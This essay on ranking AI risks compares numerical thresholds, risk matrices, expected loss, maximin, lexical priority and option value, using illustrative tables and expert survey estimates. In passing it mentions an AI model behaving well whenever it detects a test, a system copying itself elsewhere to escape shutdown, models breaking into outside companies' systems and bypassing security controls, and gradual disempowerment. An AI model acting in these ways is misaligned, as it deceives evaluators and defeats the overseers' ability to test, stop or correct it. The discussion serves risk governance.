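Regulators in other industries have used numerical risk thresholds for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made the first detailed case for using them in AI. They found that AI companies didn't seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, propose a "risk tolerance", preferably stated as a probability and a severity per unit of time. One of their examples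 appears here beside the industrial limits:

| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| AI (SaferAI's example) | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 10 percent a year |

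The AI and aviation limits are similar when applied to a whole industry, although the AI limit looks far looser because the units differ. One aircraft flying continuously at the aviation limit would have a catastrophic failure about once in 114,000 years. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at all times, they would fly 87.6 million hours a year, and the chance of at least one such failure would be about 8 percent a year. That risk may be tolerable for a plane crash or a damaged power station, but a 10 percent annual limit would allow a 65 percent chance of unrecoverable harm within a decade.

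The British nuclear figures raise a different problem, because they limit the risk to an individual. If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at the edge of "broadly acceptable", as with the residents of Huemer's ten cities. A limit for AI would also need to cover the probability of the whole event.

The British system's structure is sensible, however. It rules out risks above the upper figure, and between the two figures operators weigh the cost of further precautions against the reduction in risk. A small difference in risk therefore doesn't automatically override a large benefit unless it pushes the risk above the upper figure.

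Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, so they don't propose lexical priority. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help companies set capability thresholds. Anthropic has replaced its commitment to an absolute limit with a comparison of risks and benefits. Campos and colleagues are stricter and would stop development if a company's safeguards couldn't keep the risk within the tolerance.

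Whoever sets a strict limit still makes a trade-off when choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues list how to weigh harms against benefits among the questions to settle at that point. Settling it in advance makes it harder for a company to find reasons to accept a risk once it has a valuable model ready. All three groups think governments, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

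### Checking a limit when the estimates disagree

Anthropic's estimates for new biological weapons implied a risk of between 0.0005 and 0.2 percent per decade from each group that might make one. If a regulator set the limit at 0.01 percent, the low estimate would be a twentieth of the limit and the high one 20 times the limit, so the same evidence could justify finding the risk within the limit or over it. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and warn that thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low ones.

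Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that is wider where measurements are worse and the possible harm is greater. To allow for a twentyfold error, a company would have to lower its central estimate to 0.0005 percent. The buffer works only if someone knows roughly how large the error could be. Where that is too uncertain, they recommend tiers based on written scenarios instead of probabilities.

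Experience can't confirm that the probability of a rare harm is below a very low limit in any practical amount of time. As a rule of thumb, after n years without an event, we can be 95 percent confident only that its annual probability is below about 3/n. Confirming a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years. Confirming the aviation limit would take 3 billion flight hours, which 10,000 aircraft in constant use would complete in about 34 years. Aircraft engineers can also test parts separately and combine the failure rates, but nobody has comparable records for the steps that might lead to a loss of control over AI.

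Campos and colleagues propose turning the tolerance into pairs of intermediate targets that outsiders can check, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 percent a year, and experts judge that a model with a certain test score would pose a 2 percent risk without safeguards. The safeguards then have to prevent 95 percent of the harm. An auditor can check the test score and measure how often the safeguards work, but the 2 percent is still an expert judgement. If the true risk without safeguards is 20 percent, a company can meet both targets and still run ten times the tolerated risk.

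Not every form of lexical priority needs this number. A developer may know that a safeguard halves the risk without knowing whether it cuts it from 2 percent to 1 percent or from 0.002 percent to 0.001 percent. Knowing that the safeguard halves the risk is enough to minimise it, but not to tell whether it is below a threshold. A ban on publishing a model's weights needs no estimate once it is in force, though legislators would need some idea of the risk to decide whether the ban's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

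## Which AI risks rank highest under each approach

These rules can produce different top-ranked AI risks even when the list of risks and the estimates are the same. The example here compares five risks: fraud that uses AI, a cyberattack on infrastructure such as a power grid, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, a permanent loss of control over AI systems, and a lasting concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to take over a society and cannot be removed. The figures below are illustrative. One unit of loss is the damage that AI fraud does in a year, so the cyberattack's loss of 20 units equals 20 years of fraud.

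| Risk | Annual probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 |
| Infrastructure cyberattack | 0.2 | 20 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.005 | 5,000 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 25 |
| Loss of control | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1,000 |
| Lasting concentration of power | 0.005 | 50 a year for ever, or about 1,667 at a 3 percent discount rate | 2 × 3 = 6 | 8.3 |

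The matrix has five bins on each axis. Its likelihood boundaries are 0.2, 2, 10 and 50 percent a year, and its severity boundaries are first-year losses of 2, 10, 100 and 1,000. The rankings are as follows:

| Risk | Matrix | Expected loss | Maximin | Lexical priority for unrecoverable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4th (tied) | 5th | 5th | 5th |
| Infrastructure cyberattack | 1st | 4th | 4th | 4th |
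| Engineered pandemic | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Loss of control | 4th (tied) | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Lasting concentration of power | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

The cyberattack ranks first in the matrix because multiplying bin numbers favours risks that are middling on both axes. Loss of control has 250 times the cyberattack's expected loss but ties with fraud for last place. Concentration of power gets only a 3 for severity because the matrix uses first-year losses. Entering the full loss of 1,667 would raise its severity to 5 and its score from 6 to 10, level with the pandemic. Loss of control can't gain in the same way because it is already in the top severity bin.

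For a list of harms, maximin amounts to ranking them by loss alone. With these figures, it gives the same order as expected loss, largely because the losses vary by a factor of a million and the probabilities by only a factor of a thousand.

Lexical priority ranks concentration of power first and loss of control second. Both count as unrecoverable, so the rule orders them by probability alone, and concentration of power is five times as likely, although its expected loss is less than a hundredth as large. The other three risks follow in order of expected loss, assuming that society could recover from all of them. A threshold rule that forbade any unrecoverable harm with an annual probability above 0.2 percent would apply to concentration of power but leave loss of control to ordinary trade-offs.

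### Why option value ranks decisions

The table has no column for option value because option value depends on the decision, and the same harm can follow from a reversible decision or an irreversible one. For example, someone could engineer a pandemic using a model on a company's own servers or one whose weights anyone can download. The case for waiting is much stronger before releasing weights, because the company cannot take them back.

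Suppose that each of the five risks depends on one irreversible decision, and that postponing it for a year costs 5 units. Tests during that year would catch some share of the dangerous systems and never stop a safe one. Waiting is worthwhile if that share, multiplied by the expected loss, is more than 5:

| Risk that depends on the decision | Most that perfect tests could save | Share of dangerous systems the tests must catch |
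|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | Waiting is never worthwhile |
| Infrastructure cyberattack | 4 | Waiting is never worthwhile |
| Lasting concentration of power | 8.3 | 60 percent |
| Engineered pandemic | 25 | 20 percent |
| Loss of control | 1,000 | 0.5 percent |

Under option value, the decision about loss of control ranks highest if tests are even slightly informative, but lowest if they are uninformative, for example because a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. The case for waiting is steadier for decisions about biology, since useful tests already exist. Option value therefore ranks publishing the weights of a model that is good at biology higher than the matrix does. It also ranks giving an AI system or its owner authority that nobody could later revoke higher than the matrix does. A contract that expires after two years would rank much lower, even if it gave them the same powers.

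Waiting for evidence of danger is useful only if people can slow AI development once they have that evidence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that society may need "the option to buy time" as AI takes over more AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace. Option-value reasoning supports building these tools even if they will probably never be needed, provided the chance of needing them is large enough to justify their cost.

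### How sensitive the rankings are

If the annual probability of losing control is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, only the ranking by expected loss changes among the four. The expected loss from losing control falls from 1,000 to 1, the same as for fraud, and the pandemic moves into first place. The maximin ranking stays the same because maximin ignores probability. The matrix score stays at 5 because the lowest likelihood bin covers everything below 0.2 percent. Under lexical priority, loss of control remains second, ahead of a pandemic that is 5,000 times as likely.

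With the other figures unchanged, loss of control has the highest expected loss whenever its annual probability is above 1 in 40,000. This threshold is a 200th of the pandemic's probability, because loss of control is 200 times as bad. If it were only twice as bad, it would have to be more than half as likely as the pandemic to rank first.

The rank of concentrated power depends on other inputs. With a discount rate of 1 percent instead of 3 percent, its loss rises to 5,000 and it ties with the pandemic on expected loss. Under lexical priority, its rank depends on how often such a concentration would be permanent. If people could eventually undo nine out of ten, the annual probability of an unrecoverable one would be 0.05 percent, and loss of control would rank first. The two risks would tie if one in five were permanent.

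### What experts and forecasters expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few surveys that compare AI risks with each other. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

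They did this for two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and in the other they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are some of the average probabilities for the top level, "catastrophic":

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 percent | 12 percent |
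| Centralisation of power | 18.0 percent | 11 percent |
| Misalignment | About 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |

The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at about 15 to 28 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12 to 25 percent for centralisation of power, so the survey can't show which is more likely to be catastrophic.

The definition of "catastrophic" is a more serious problem for ranking permanent harms. The level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses and also includes an existential threat to humanity, so a cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses would count the same as extinction. "Authoritarian lock-in" is at this level too, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million. The scale mentions reversibility only for environmental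 damage. The answers can't be used for a lexical ranking because they don't show how much of the 18 percent for centralised power refers to something permanent.

The experts may also have been unusually worried, since some volunteered and they rated only risks in their own fields. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

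A narrower definition gives much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1 percent and 10 percent if it is rapid.

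Experts can also disagree far more than these medians suggest. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discussed it at length. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years is above 10 percent.

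These estimates cover different events, and none is exactly a permanent loss of control. As a rough test, though, each can replace the illustrative figure of 0.1 percent a year, spread evenly over its period:

| Estimate | Approximate annual probability | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 0.12 percent by 2100 | 0.0016 percent | 16 | 5 |
| 2026 survey, slow progress, 2 percent by 2100 | 0.03 percent | 270 | 5 |
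| 2026 survey, rapid progress, 10 percent by 2100 | 0.14 percent | 1,400 | 5 |
| Concerned group, 20 percent by 2100 | 0.3 percent | 2,900 | 10 |
| Anthropic researcher, 10 percent in ten years | 1 percent | 10,500 | 10 |

Loss of control has the highest expected loss in every row except the sceptics', where the pandemic ranks first with 25. It never ranks first in the matrix, where even a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade ranks below the cyberattack, which scores 12. Loss of control would rank first there only if its annual probability were above 2 percent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions a reported estimate above that threshold, in which Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 percent, or about 33 percent a year, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

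Klainerman also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but did not specify a period, so the figure cannot be used in an annual ranking. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The irreversibility would matter under a lexical rule, but the warning includes no number to compare with a threshold.

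Shendruk objects that such probabilities sound scientific but have no data behind them, and she is right that nobody can check them against a record of past cases. But ranking by expected loss doesn't require a precise figure, only a judgment about whether the annual probability is above or below 1 in 40,000. Anyone who thinks even that judgment is impossible can't use expected loss. A lack of reliable probabilities doesn't make the risk negligible, and it is the first of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin.

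In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the general public 35 percent. The experts' figure implies about 4 percent a year for all such events combined, so 20 percent a year for one very damaging cyberattack looks too high. At 4 percent, the cyberattack would score 3 × 3 = 9, and the pandemic would rank highest.

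Fraud's matrix score, by contrast, could rise. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses from AI fraud grew in the same proportion, they would exceed 2 units a year in either case. Fraud's matrix score would then double to 10, equal to the pandemic's, although its expected loss would still be no more than 3.3.

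### Which harms people could recover from

Society can recover from fraud, even if many victims never get their money back. It has also recovered from cyberattacks on infrastructure so far. When hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, operators restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. Restoring power would take far longer if an attack destroyed many large transformers, and manual controls help only where staff still know how to use them.

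Pandemics have killed far more people than infrastructure attacks. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover, but European societies survived. This is some evidence that societies could recover from an engineered pandemic, though an attacker could release several pathogens at once, and modern cities depend on supply chains that medieval ones didn't have. If one engineered pandemic in 100 proved unrecoverable, the annual probability of that outcome would be 0.005 percent, and engineered pandemics would remain third under lexical priority. If one in five did, engineered pandemics would tie with loss of control.

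The illustrative list defines loss of control as permanent, but real cases could be temporary. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. A sudden loss might end if engineers shut down the servers, unless the system had already copied itself elsewhere. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Gradually handing decisions to AI is one way to lose that capacity, but the paper considers the loss irreversible only in extreme scenarios.

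*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people might lose control of the economy without noticing. As AI does more of the work, labour's share of the economy falls towards zero, but people may remain wealthy through investments, redistribution or a universal basic income. AI systems also make more of the economic decisions, until most activity no longer serves human purposes. An assessor who looked only at first-year losses could record this as a gain, because incomes might be rising.

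It is less clear what would make gradual disempowerment permanent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI's decisions, and eventually can't take back control of those decisions. This is an argument about incentives, and each step could fail. For example, governments have taken back privatised railways and broken up monopolies. But they relied on officials who understood those industries, and under this argument such people might no longer exist.

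*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The paper scores influence from 0 to 1 and estimates permanence separately, so a low influence score alone does not show that the loss is irreversible. Assessors still have to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

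Concentrated power has often proved reversible. Spain, Chile and South Korea all became democracies after long dictatorships. Rulers die, their allies quarrel, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. The worry about coups that use AI is that a small group would no longer need soldiers, officials or workers who can refuse to cooperate. Saeri and colleagues cite a similar argument that labour withdrawal, consumer choice and voting become weaker checks on power as AI replaces human work and thought. One of their experts described the centralisation of power as self-reinforcing and "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone".

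AI could also keep enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler's death, which is one way values could become locked in. That would remove the most common way for personal rule to end, but rival countries could still intervene and the AI system could fail. Forecasts provide little evidence about whether such rule would be permanent. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The survey didn't cover how long they would stay authoritarian.

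The evidence that a concentration of power could be permanent is mostly theoretical. People have ended such concentrations before, but at a time when rulers needed human help. Someone who gives more weight to this history might put the chance of permanence below one in five, which would rank loss of control first under lexical priority.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Some critics think that ranking extinction or loss of control highest distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contrasts unemployment, bias and concentrated computing power, which people can observe, with catastrophes that depend on developments nobody had yet seen, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation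 and the concentration of power.

Events in 2026 have weakened this argument where it relies on a lack of warning signs. AI models have broken into outside companies' systems, and Anthropic has decided that expected progress in automated AI research meets its threshold. Neither development shows that a catastrophe is likely.

Many AI researchers seem more worried about other risks than about existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey from June and July 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and the effect on jobs (7 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already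 concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

The survey is good evidence of what worried researchers in mid-2024, but weaker evidence of how to rank the risks. Someone who expects widespread misuse and puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably name misuse as the bigger worry, even if they calculated a far larger expected loss from extinction. "Malicious use" could also include an engineered pandemic. Invitations went to 99,516 people, and those who replied may not be typical. AI has also advanced a great deal since then.

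*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. A poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) found a similar mix of concerns. About 8 in 10 American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give priority to protecting workers.

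People can worry about both extreme risks and current harms, but a regulator with 50 inspectors has to divide them between the two. The review that describes Hoes and Gilardi's experiment leaves open whether talk of extreme risks affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extreme risks distracts from current harms. For instance, warnings about extinction may not cause investment in AI, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation in favour of self-regulation could have that effect.

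The ranking rule itself can crowd out lower-ranked risks. Saeri and colleagues mention an international standard that advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. With the illustrative figures, loss of control would get 96 percent of the effort and fraud 0.1 percent. Under strict lexical priority, fraud might get none. The matrix has the opposite fault, because it would direct most of the effort to cyberattacks and rank loss of control as no more urgent than fraud.

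A better way to divide a budget is to ask how much harm the next unit of spending would prevent. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) applies this reasoning to whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He writes that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. On the illustrative figures, reducing the risk of losing control by a thousandth of its current level would prevent as much expected loss as eliminating fraud.

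A safety team may never find out whether its work changed the chance of a catastrophe, whereas a bank that introduces a new check on payments can see within months whether fraud has fallen. This is a good reason to keep funding work on present harms, where the results are visible, even for someone who accepts that loss of control has the largest expected loss.

Some work helps with both short-term and long-term risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price answered a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. He argued that responsible regulation has to deal with short-term and long-term risks, and with the connections between them. For example, a rule requiring companies to report when their models bypass security controls would help victims of ordinary hacking and provide evidence about loss of control.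 Fraud and engineered pandemics have much less in common, so a regulator that has to choose between them still needs a way to rank them.
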